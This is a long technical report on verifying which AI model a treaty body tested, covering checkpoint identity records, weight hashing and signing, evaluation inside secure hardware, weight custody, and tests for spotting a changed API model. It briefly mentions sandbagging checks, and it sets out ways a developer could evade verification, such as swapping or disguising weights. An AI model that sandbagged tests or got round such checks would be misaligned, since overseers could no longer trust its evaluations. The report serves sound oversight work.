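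DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over nineteen months the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A report that cites only "deepseek-chat" could refer to any of them. However, DeepSeek published notes on these releases, so a tester who also recorded the date could look up which release was current. The tester still couldn't find a change that the company left out of its change log. Such logs cover launches better than later changes. Eight of the nine companies keep one, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions.

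Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, comes closest to what a treaty body needs. It identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that other providers could offer such identifiers but choose not to. This seems right for weights, since publishing a hash does not reveal the file. A whole service is harder to identify this way, because a single hash over weights and software would change with every minor repair. This is a good reason to record the weights, the tokenizer and the serving software separately. Replicate's customers still rely on the company to run the version that the hash identifies.

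Other hosts often omit details that affect the output. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI publishes the precision it uses. By default, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters that OpenAI's own API lacks. In both cases, recording the model's name and even a matching weight hash would leave part of the configuration unknown.

Outside testers don't always record what they tested more precisely than developers do. AISI distinguished its two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview as an earlier and a newer one, which gives their order but would not help anyone else identify either of them.

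### The best score of several checkpoints

Anthropic received partial credit because of how it reported some scores. The company states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But according to Abraham and Bucknall, it reports the highest score from several internal snapshots for some dangerous capabilities, including versions without safeguards.

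A company that wants to know how dangerous its training run might be should look at the best score that any checkpoint achieved on each test, because a single checkpoint may have done badly through bad luck or over-cautious training. But these maxima may not describe any one model. Suppose checkpoint A scores 40% at finding software flaws and 65% at exploiting them, while checkpoint B scores 60% and 45%. The maxima are 60% and 65%, a combination that neither checkpoint achieved. A developer that holds both could use B to find flaws and A to exploit them, so the maxima may still fairly describe what the developer can do, but they don't describe any model that a customer could use.

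Taking the maximum also makes scores look higher than they are. If five checkpoints would each solve 47% of a large pool of tasks, and each is tested on a separate random set of 200, the best of the five scores will average about 51%. There is roughly a 70% chance that at least one score reaches 50%, so if that were the threshold, a body that reported only the maximum would probably announce that it had been crossed when every checkpoint was below it. If all five attempt the same tasks, their chance errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller.

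Pooling results from several checkpoints can also misrepresent the final model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for refusals and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test). Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one. If only the final model sandbagged, the pooled rate would understate how often the released model did so.

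The remedy takes little work because the testers already have the separate results. They can publish a score and an identity record for each checkpoint, along with the maximum score.

### Rebuilding a record afterwards

Sometimes nobody kept a proper record, and a tribunal has to work out later what a tester probably used. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes a four-stage protocol that could help with part of this. Xi designed it to identify models that companies release anonymously under codenames, and did not try it on the record of a past evaluation.

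In Stage 0, the investigator searches the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, for a copy of the model's listing from its launch. They note the declared configuration: how much text the model accepts, how much it can write, its reasoning controls, and whether it takes images, sound or video. In Stage 1, they compare these details with the platform's catalogue to find candidate models. In Stage 2, they compare how the candidates' tokenizers count the same text, and in Stage 3 they examine behaviour, such as error messages and knowledge of recent events.

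The archived page matters because listings change. When Xi first compared seven anonymous models with current listings, only one matched exactly. Five matched when Xi used specifications from the time of launch. In the final set of ten models, seven matched exactly, two differed by 0.1% in the amount of text they accepted, and one matched partly. None pointed to the wrong company. But Xi could include only models whose identity had since become known and whose launch page survived, so this tests whether archived listings are accurate, not how often the full protocol identifies a model.

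The tokenizer comparison in Stage 2 uses the token count that a service reports for each request, which includes a hidden system prompt of some fixed length s. If the user's text u takes t(u) tokens, the service reports s + t(u). Two services with the same tokenizer have the same t(u), so their counts differ by s₁ − s₂ whatever the text. A short Chinese question used 102 tokens on an anonymous model called Ox Alpha and 27 on GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. A long Chinese text used 198 and 123, so the difference was 75 both times. Short texts alone can mislead, because three unrelated models also showed constant or nearly constant differences on them. With one of those models, the difference ranged from 69 to 77 once Xi used more texts.

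On 23 August 2026, Xi's measurements suggested that the anonymous model Ox Alpha belonged to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line. Three days later, Zhipu confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had not predicted the "Flash" variant, and the tokenizer could not have identified it, because GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share one. This is the only case in which the full protocol identified an anonymous model before its owner did, and Xi had not filed a sealed prediction.

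The most useful lesson from past evaluations may be to keep the token counts. If testers saved them, an investigator could compare them with a candidate model's counts for the same texts, even long after the provider had pointed the alias to another model. A mismatch would be good evidence against the candidate. A match would narrow the search to a family of models but would not identify the checkpoint.

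Archived pages can also supply a few other entries. According to Feedbagel's *Analysis of System Prompt Changes Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 Models*, Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat products and keeps an archive going back to July 2024. But a listing or a published prompt is only the company's own account. It can't supply a weight hash, and hosts seldom publish their precision or serving software. An archived copy also shows what a page said on a particular date, but not when the page changed. Abraham and Bucknall used copies from twelve, six, three and one months before their scoring date. If a detail differed between the oldest two, the company could have changed it at any time in the six months between them.

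### The completed record for K-3

In March the body's staff ran K-3 on a machine at the developer's site. The record attached to its result of 116 out of 200 tasks reads as follows.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | 7c1e…b904 (shortened), covering all weight files | Body, before the first task and after the last |
| Parent checkpoint | K-base, saved 14 January | Developer, unchecked |
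| Training stage | Trained to follow instructions, with no refusal training | Developer; the body saw no refusals in 200 tasks |
| Tokenizer | The developer's file, with its own hash | Body |
| Precision | 16 bits per weight | Body, from the files |
| Adapters | None | Body, from the start-up log |
| System prompt | The body's task instructions, full text in the annex | Body |
| Tools | Command line and Python in a sealed container, no internet | Body |
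| Filters | None | Body, from the machine's set-up |
| Reasoning budget | Highest reasoning setting, 5 million tokens per task | Body |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, one attempt per task | Body |
| Serving software | Developer's build; version and hardware in the annex | Developer; the body recorded a hash of the build |
| Access route | Direct control of the machine by the body's staff | Body |
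| Dates | Test from 9 March, 08:00 UTC, to 13 March, 17:30 UTC; weights saved 20 February | Body for the test; developer for the weights |
| Relation to released models | No released model identical to K-3; no estimate of the difference from later releases | Developer |

The last row comes from STREAM's criterion 3(i). The body could observe most of the other entries directly because its staff controlled the machine. If they had tested K-3 through the developer's API, the developer would have been the only source of information about the weights, precision, adapters, filters and serving software.

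The developer's statement is still the only evidence of which checkpoint was the parent. The record also doesn't show how K-3 compares with the model the public uses, because K-4 was not yet out.

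## Hashing, signing and keeping the tested weights

K-3's record identifies its weights by the hash 7c1e…b904. That hash settles a later dispute only if both sides can compute it the same way and someone still has the weights file.

### From weight files to one hash

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 value, so a match is very strong evidence that two files are identical. For a large model it helps to hash the data in pieces and combine the results:

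1. The body and the developer agree on a file format and on the order of the data, because the same numbers in another order give another hash.
2. The body cuts the data into chunks of equal size and hashes each one.
3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root.
4. The body signs the root with its private key, and an independent time-stamping service signs the root together with the date.

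A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. Splitting it into 64 MB chunks gives 31,250 hashes, which take up 1 MB. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so the tree needs 15 rounds (2¹⁵ = 32,768). To prove that one chunk belongs to the model, the developer supplies the chunk and 15 sibling hashes (480 bytes in total), one per round. The verifier hashes the chunk to get h₀, computes h₁ = H(h₀, s₁) with the first sibling s₁, repeats this with each remaining sibling to reach h₁₅, and compares h₁₅ with the signed root.

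A body that holds the whole file doesn't need such proofs, because it can hash the file itself. At 2 GB a second, hashing 2 TB takes about 17 minutes. The tree is useful when the developer will show only parts of the file, or when two copies differ and the body wants to find where. If 1% of the chunks differ from the original, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one that differs. If only one chunk differs, the chance is below 1%, so spot checks are unlikely to catch a small, targeted edit.

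The timestamp shows that the root existed by a certain date. It doesn't show when the developer trained the weights.

### Different hashes for the same model

Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, offers a tool that automatically converts models from PyTorch's older file format to a safer one called safetensors, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). The conversion doesn't change the weights, but it changes the files and therefore their hashes. Splitting the same weights into 40 files instead of 20 also changes the hashes.

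A canonical format removes both problems. Models store their weights in named tables of numbers called tensors. The body sorts the tensors by name and writes out each one's name, dimensions and number format, then its numbers in a fixed byte order. It then hashes the result. Anyone who applies the same rules to the same weights gets the same root, however the developer has packed the files.

Changing the precision is different because it rounds the weights themselves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their 8-bit copies. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test and its copy scored 77.8%, a difference that hardly matters for most purposes. But the smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test. The hash changes completely in both cases, so only a test can show whether the ability changed too.

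The body can at least check whether a reduced-precision copy came from the stored original. If the conversion always gives the same output for the same input, the body can rerun it on the original and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the copy. Software engineers call this a reproducible build, and Ristea and Mavroudis count it among the practices that make references to ordinary software stable.

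A developer could also disguise a model by reordering the internal units of a layer and rearranging their connections to match. In most neural networks, this changes every hash of the affected tensors, but the model still computes the same thing apart from tiny rounding differences. A hash mismatch is therefore weak evidence that two models differ, although it proves that their files do.

A match covers only the hashed files, so the body should also hash the system prompt, the filters and the tool settings separately. If the developer later changes a filter, only that filter's hash will change, and both parties can see which part is new.

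### The OpenSSF model-signing specification

The software industry already has a standard way to record such hashes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing a manifest, which lists all of a model's files with their hashes. Signing each file separately would make it easier for files from different versions to get mixed together. For extremely large models, the signer can hash portions of a file. A root hash over the whole manifest lets other documents cite the model by a single value.

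CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature kept in a separate file, so that signing doesn't alter the model. One signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signer can use an organisation's existing certificates, a bare key, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that removes the need to manage a long-lived key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* warns that many organisations disapprove of self-signed certificates. A tribunal should also disapprove of them, because such a certificate shows only that whoever made the key also signed the file.

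An insider could alter a model between training and publication, so CoSAI wants developers to sign the model as early as possible and users to check the signature just before loading the model into memory. K-3's testers followed the second rule by hashing the weights before the first task, and went further by hashing them again after the last task.

The parties also have to agree which files to verify. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its signed Granite models, requires that nobody has added, removed or modified a file, yet the command it gives skips the version-control files that Git adds to the folder. That exception is harmless, but a party that could write its own exceptions might leave out a file that affects the model's behaviour.

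Some downloadable models are already signed. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 carries an OMS signature, and NVIDIA says it signs each version. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the specification, also reports working with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their creators upload them. A public signature would be of little use to customers who reach a model only through an API, since they have no file to check against it. For anyone outside the company to check the signature, the developer would have to show them the file. That outsider could be a treaty body, for example.

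OMS can carry further claims about a model, and CoSAI gives a benchmark score as an example. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but a developer can still sign a false score.

### Committing to a checkpoint before a dispute

A developer can use a hash to commit to a checkpoint without showing the weights to anyone. When it releases K-4 in May, it picks a long random number r, computes c = H(r, root) and gives c to the body. If a dispute arises, it reveals r and lets the body hash the weights. Any other file would give a different c, so the developer can't swap in a weaker model after it learns what the dispute is about.

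*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) notes that such a hash hides its contents only if they are hard to guess. Nobody could guess a trillion weights, but an outsider could hash likely values of a temperature setting until one matched. Including r in the hash prevents this.

Mathematically, a developer can commit to five checkpoints and reveal only the most convenient one. Imamura sees the same weakness in audits, since a developer may run many and disclose only the favourable results. A treaty could require one numbered commitment per release, with a signed statement such as "these are the weights we serve as K-4 from 12 May". Other evidence, including attestation of the live service, can then contradict that statement. A commitment also doesn't stop the developer from deleting K-4.

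### Evaluation inside secure hardware

A hash identifies a file, but outsiders normally have only the tester's word that a reported score came from that file. Secure hardware can provide evidence that they can check.

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the hash with the value expected for the approved software. If the software is public, the outsider can calculate the expected value themselves. If it is secret, the attestation confirms only that software with that hash is running. Imamura set out to solve this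 problem.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE for model evaluation. The TEE starts from public software and creates an encryption key. The developer encrypts its model with that key and sends it to the TEE. The auditor does the same with the test code and data, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, then signs an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, code and data, and publishes the attestation in a log. This would suit the K-3 treaty, because the developer would never see the sealed tasks and the body would never hold a readable copy of the weights.

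The TEE can also attest that it made a reduced-precision copy from a particular original. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this attestation to persuade others that auditing the copy is a valid approximation of auditing the full model. The attestation proves where the copy came from, but how well the copy approximates the original has to be measured. In the tests by Schnabl and colleagues, a 4-bit copy inside the TEE scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and the 16-bit model outside it scored 58.9%, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could handle.

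The paper's demonstration was small. It ran Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks and no tasks that used tools. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the same model on a graphics processor (GPU). The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that figure is for ordinary processors outside a TEE. The prices in the paper, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, imply a factor of about 48. If K-3 used its full budget of 5 million tokens on each of the 200 tasks, one machine producing 1.84 tokens a second would need about 17 years.

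Secure GPUs have removed most of that slowdown. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one NVIDIA H100 and lost 15% of throughput with a single request but less than 3% with 64 at once. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) used an H100 with Intel's secure processors to attest evaluation, fine-tuning and quantization, which added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the loss of throughput was fairly stable across two model sizes.

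These experiments each used a single GPU, while a 2 TB model would need the memory of at least 25 H100s. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation of the technology. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between GPUs, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports almost normal speed after tuning. The technical barrier to testing a frontier model this way is therefore much lower than in 2025, though none of these papers demonstrates a dangerous-capability test with tools on a model of that size.

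Trust is a harder problem, because anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the hardware maker. The makers in these experiments (Intel, NVIDIA and Amazon) are all American, which another government might not accept. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This weakens confidentiality, because one broken TEE would be enough to leak the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the memory connections, from the threats their system handles. In a treaty dispute, the body should worry about these attacks in particular, because the developer may own the building and the machine.

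The test software also needs scrutiny. Imamura points out that an attestation accurately identifies a tool even if the tool is malicious and somebody has built it into the approved software. His prototype checked Python code for security flaws, but he says model weights could also be an input.

For K-3, having the body's staff control the machine directly was simpler and probably more convincing. Attested evaluation is most useful when inspectors can't visit or when the developer refuses to give them access to the weights.

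### Who keeps the weights

Once the body has recorded a hash of the tested file, nobody can pass off another file as the tested one. The remaining risks are that the file disappears, somebody steals it, or the developer refuses a second test. Each arrangement below reduces some of these risks but increases others.

| Arrangement | Theft | Substitution or loss | Re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the file under the body's seal | No extra copy to steal | The hash exposes a swap, but the developer can delete the file | Needs the developer's cooperation |
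| A third party holds a copy in escrow | Thieves gain a second target | Low, if the body hashes the deposit | Possible without the developer, if the deposit includes the serving software |
| Several parties jointly control an encrypted copy | Thieves need the file and enough key shares | Low, unless too many key shares go missing | Possible once enough key holders agree |
| Developer keeps the file and inspectors test on site | No copy leaves the site | The hash exposes a swapped file, but the developer owns the hardware | Needs a new visit and a surviving file |

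Joint control relies on splitting the encryption key. Suppose the key is a number s. A trusted device picks a random number a and defines the line y = s + ax, using arithmetic modulo a large prime. It gives the body, the developer and a neutral institution one point each on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore s, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. The body and the neutral institution can therefore authorise a re-test over the developer's objection, and no party can open the file alone.

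The protection ends when two parties combine their shares, because whoever controls the machine that decrypts the weights can copy them. The re-test therefore has to run inside a TEE or on an isolated machine that all sides watch. If it does, joint control looks like the best choice for K-3. The developer and the neutral institution could each store an encrypted copy, so that neither could destroy the evidence by deleting its own.

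### How many checkpoints to keep

Proposals for verifying AI treaties also depend on stored checkpoints to check that a developer trained a model as declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a verifier pick random pairs of adjacent checkpoints and repeat the training between them. If the declared data and code lead from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, that supports the declaration. The paper warns that the "training" code could simply overwrite the weights with values prepared in advance, so the verifier also has to inspect the code. The check is possible only if the developer has kept the intermediate checkpoints, the data and the code.

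*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a trusted execution environment hashes the weights and inference code during evaluation, and a verifier compares the result with hashes from training and deployment. The verifier establishes the training hash by repeating part of the training run and comparing the final weights. The paper estimated in June 2025 that this method was one to four years away, and left open whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough. It rates developers' own unverified evaluation reports as providing very little confidence.

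If a verifier repeats a training run and compares hashes, a single different bit in the weights will make the hashes differ. Cai and colleagues found that hosted copies of two open models never exactly reproduced the output of local copies over 100 prompts, even with random sampling turned off, which they attribute to differences in GPU arithmetic and serving software. Repeated training would have the same problem unless the developer had made the original run exactly reproducible, so a verifier may have to accept weights that are very close but not identical.

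Storing checkpoints is cheap compared with the training run. A checkpoint from which training can resume contains the optimiser state as well as the weights, which might bring a trillion-parameter model to 14 TB. A hundred of these would take up 1,400 TB and cost roughly $28,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Every additional copy has to be guarded against theft, however. A treaty concerned only with capability disputes could require keeping just the tested checkpoint, its parent and each released version.

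### Lessons from chemical samples

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has decades of experience with disputed physical evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors take samples themselves or watch the inspected state take them, and the state may keep a portion. Inspectors analyse the samples on site where possible. Otherwise, they seal and document the samples and send them to at least two laboratories. The OPCW designates these laboratories in advance, and they must keep passing its proficiency tests. The inspected state can therefore check the findings against its own portion, and an error by one laboratory should show up when the OPCW compares the results.

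Much of this also applies to AI models. A treaty body could approve testing institutes in advance, give two of them the same weights and tasks, and let the developer repeat the test on its own copy. A hash can partly replace a seal. It is better for showing that the contents are unchanged, because it works even after many people have handled them, while a seal shows only that nobody has opened the container.

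But custody of files also differs from custody of samples. Analysis uses up a chemical sample, while anyone with access to weights can copy them perfectly and test them as often as they like. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so an intact seal on one copy doesn't show whether others exist. Sending a nerve agent to a second laboratory adds a modest risk, but if weights go to a second institute, a leak at either one could put the model permanently beyond anyone's control, so it's safer to bring the testers to the weights. Testers also need the full set of weights to find out what a model can do, whereas a few millilitres of a liquid can be enough to test the whole batch.

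The OPCW also sends its laboratories control samples with known contents, to check that they detect what they should. In April 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating agent, in samples from Salisbury. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample the OPCW had prepared, and had nothing to do with the Salisbury samples. The OPCW could answer because it had recorded what it put in each control sample.

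### Positive controls on reloaded weights

A positive control is a test whose correct result the tester already knows. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one can matter. Kim, Hong and colleagues checked language models for a programming fault that lets later words influence the processing of earlier ones, by changing the last token of an input and looking for changes at earlier positions. Three checkpoints from the Falcon-H1 model family showed no such changes, which normally means a model is free of the fault.

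The researchers had also planted 24 faults in each model. Their method located all 192 in eight other models but detected none in the three Falcon-H1 checkpoints, because those models, as loaded, gave identical outputs whatever the input. The numbers they produced still looked plausible. Kim and colleagues never found the cause and make no claim about whether the models themselves are sound. They now accept a clean result only if the positive control passes on the same loaded copy.

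Their test concerned a software fault, but the rule also applies to capability tests. A matching hash proves that the right file is on the disk, but not that the software has loaded it correctly. The wrong tokenizer or a missing piece of GPU code can weaken a model even if its weights are intact. Testers would notice a copy that ignored its input, because its answers would be nonsense. A copy that is only weakened is more dangerous because the fault is harder to notice. If K-3 scored 45% on a re-test instead of 58%, the developer could present that as proof that the model had always been below the threshold.

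The control also has to resemble the real test. Kim and colleagues first used inputs of 48 tokens and found nothing wrong with any model they could check. With longer inputs, they found the fault in two released models, starting at 128 tokens in one and 256 in the other. A body that re-tests long hacking tasks therefore can't rely on a few short questions to show that the model works. Three other models on the researchers' list wouldn't load without specialised GPU code, so the stored copy should include the serving software and instructions for the hardware as well as the weights.

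The best time to prepare a control is during the original test. In March the body could save some of K-3's answers and the probabilities K-3 gave each token, then check later that a reloaded copy gives similar probabilities for the same answers. It shouldn't require an exact match, because different hardware produces small differences. It could also pick 30 practice tasks, separate from the sealed 200 and of similar length, that K-3 solves at least 95% of the time. To find them, it has to run each candidate task many times, because K-3 may solve a task once by luck.

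With a pass mark of 26 out of 30, an intact copy that solves 95% of such tasks would fail the control about 2% of the time, and a damaged copy that solves only 70% would pass about 3% of the time. If the reloaded K-3 solved 22, the body would have to repair the set-up and start again, and any score from that copy on the sealed tasks would not count as evidence for or against the March finding.

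## Checking that the served model is the tested model

A positive control shows that the body's stored copy of K-3 works, but not which model customers reach through the developer's API, where outsiders see only what the service returns. Methods for comparing a live service with a tested model require different kinds of access, from an ordinary customer account to special hardware in the developer's data centre. Nearly all of them are better at detecting differences between two systems than at confirming that they are the same.

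### Provider metadata

OpenAI's older API returns a short code called system_fingerprint with each response. OpenAI says the code identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the code could be used as a stable reference. They sent the same prompt repeatedly to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots, between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using a single account and constant settings. They collected 69,600 codes, 11,600 for each name.

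Every model name returned many different codes. The steadiest, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37, and its most common code appeared in 18.8% of responses. The alias gpt-4.1 returned 223, none of them in more than 7.2% of responses. For gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the most common code appeared in 10.2% of responses, so two responses picked at random from the whole period would share a code at most about one time in ten. A testing body that recorded one code in March and a different one in May would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model had changed.

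So the field is not a stable reference, even for dated snapshots, but the changing codes don't show that OpenAI changed the weights. The researchers kept their own requests constant, so the variation came from OpenAI's side. A different server or routing rule could cause it as easily as new weights could, and OpenAI has not documented exactly what the code covers. Evidence from the year before suggests that the weights were fairly stable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) followed 19 OpenAI endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one company) with a much more direct measure and found no changes. One of the 19 was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they tracked from June to December 2025. The two studies cover different months, so the weights could still have changed in spring 2026.

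A tester who had logged thousands of codes could make a reasonable guess about where an alias pointed at the time. The alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 codes, 94% of the snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. The snapshots from May and November 2024 shared no codes with any other name. The guess would still depend on OpenAI's own labels, and OpenAI has deprecated the field containing the codes and left it out of its newer API.

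### Why identical weights give different answers

Anyone who compares outputs has to allow for variation that the weights don't cause. Some of it is deliberate. The model calculates a score zᵢ for each possible next token i, and the server picks a token at random with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all the probability. Testers can therefore remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, if the provider lets them.

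The rest comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In one common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048. Adding 1 to 2048 twice therefore gives 2048, while adding the two 1s first and then 2048 gives 2050. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the server's processors add numbers. Different processors and software versions can also change this order.

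The resulting differences in the scores are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. If each token had a 0.5% chance of flipping, 63% of 200-token answers would diverge. Effects like this probably explain the mismatches that Cai and colleagues found between hosted and local copies. Chauvin and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab traced differences between runs on a single GPU to batch size and proposed GPU code that removes them. A provider would have to adopt such code before outsiders could simply check for identical answers.

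### Capability scores as an identity test

An obvious check is to repeat the capability test and see whether the score has changed. For two models that both score near p, the number of tasks needed to detect a difference d with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing it) at the usual 5% level is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p at 50% and d at 5 points, n is about 1,570 tasks per model. With the treaty's 200 sealed tasks, the body would detect a 5-point difference only about 17% of the time, and could reliably detect only differences of 14 points or more. Comparing the models task by task reduces the number of tasks needed, but it usually remains in the hundreds.

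A matching score is weak evidence that the served model is the tested one, because two unrelated models can both score 58%. Changing a model's weights can also raise its score when you would expect it to fall. Cai and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B scored 29.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, while its 8-bit copy scored 33.2%. They point out that a provider who doesn't disclose the temperature can blame a low score on that setting.

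Benchmark questions are more useful for detecting a changed model when testers compare accuracy on each question separately. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built TinyChange, a collection of 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, to compare detection methods. In one method, they asked each model 100 algebra questions ten times and compared its accuracy question by question. This gave an AUC of 0.88, meaning that a randomly chosen altered copy produced a larger discrepancy than an unaltered one 88% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But running this test every hour would cost $332 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and other methods detect the same changes for much less.

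### Comparing samples of text

Suppose the body saved some of K-4's answers in May and wants to know in September whether the API still serves the same system. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem, which is to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their test works as follows:

1. The testers choose a set of prompts, 25 in the main experiments, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each system. The answers are up to 50 tokens long, at temperature 1.
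2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both answers have the same token.
3. They average these counts within the first sample (k₁₁), within the second (k₂₂) and between the two (k₁₂), and calculate D = k₁₁ + k₂₂ − 2k₁₂.
4. They shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D at least as large as the original.

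If two answers from May agree at 12 positions on average, two from September at 14, and one from each month at 11, then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. D would be close to zero for two identical systems. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy.

With 250 answers from each system, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, but good at detecting further training. After only 42 training steps on computer code, it detected the altered Llama-3 8B more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated text from Wikipedia.

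In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. They counted an endpoint as different only if it failed the test against both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Each audit cost at most $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

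A large distance doesn't always mean a large difference in ability. On a coding test, distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the gap between two systems' scores. Some pairs had a large distance because both systems failed nearly everything, but in different ways. If K-4's September answers failed this test, the body would know that something had changed since May, but it would have to repeat the capability test to find out whether the 41% still held.

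Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three resellers that offer well-known models through unofficial "shadow" APIs, and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that the service is genuine, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Border inputs

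*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that uses the rounding noise. It looks for very short prompts, called border inputs, on which a model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt nearly always yields the same first token, while a border input sometimes yields one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. A small change in the weights is usually enough to break the tie, after which the model gives only one of the two.

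Ties between tokens help testers detect small changes in a model's weights. When two tokens are tied, lowering the temperature towards zero makes the test increasingly sensitive, because any difference in score, however small, eventually determines which token is chosen, whereas if one token is clearly ahead, lowering the temperature hides small changes because the same token is chosen anyway. Ties increase sensitivity to almost every possible change to the weights, so testers can benefit from them without access to the model itself.

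To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They then record 50 answers to each of up to five border inputs and check a few new answers each day. On an enlarged version of TinyChange, their method reached an AUC of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. A version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same cost.

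Small daily samples produce many false alarms. If a border input splits evenly between two tokens, three new answers will all be the same 25% of the time by chance. With ten answers, that falls to 0.2%. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days with only three answers per prompt, so they averaged over the prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, of which they found eight. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. The other seven have no such direct confirmation, though two may relate to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model.

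The ties depend partly on accidental noise in providers' systems. If a provider removed the noise, testers would probably find fewer border inputs, but they could then compare answers exactly, which would be an even better test.

### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each of the most likely tokens, called log probabilities. A single response then contains several precise numbers instead of one word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. After repeating this, they average the values for each token and calculate

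S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

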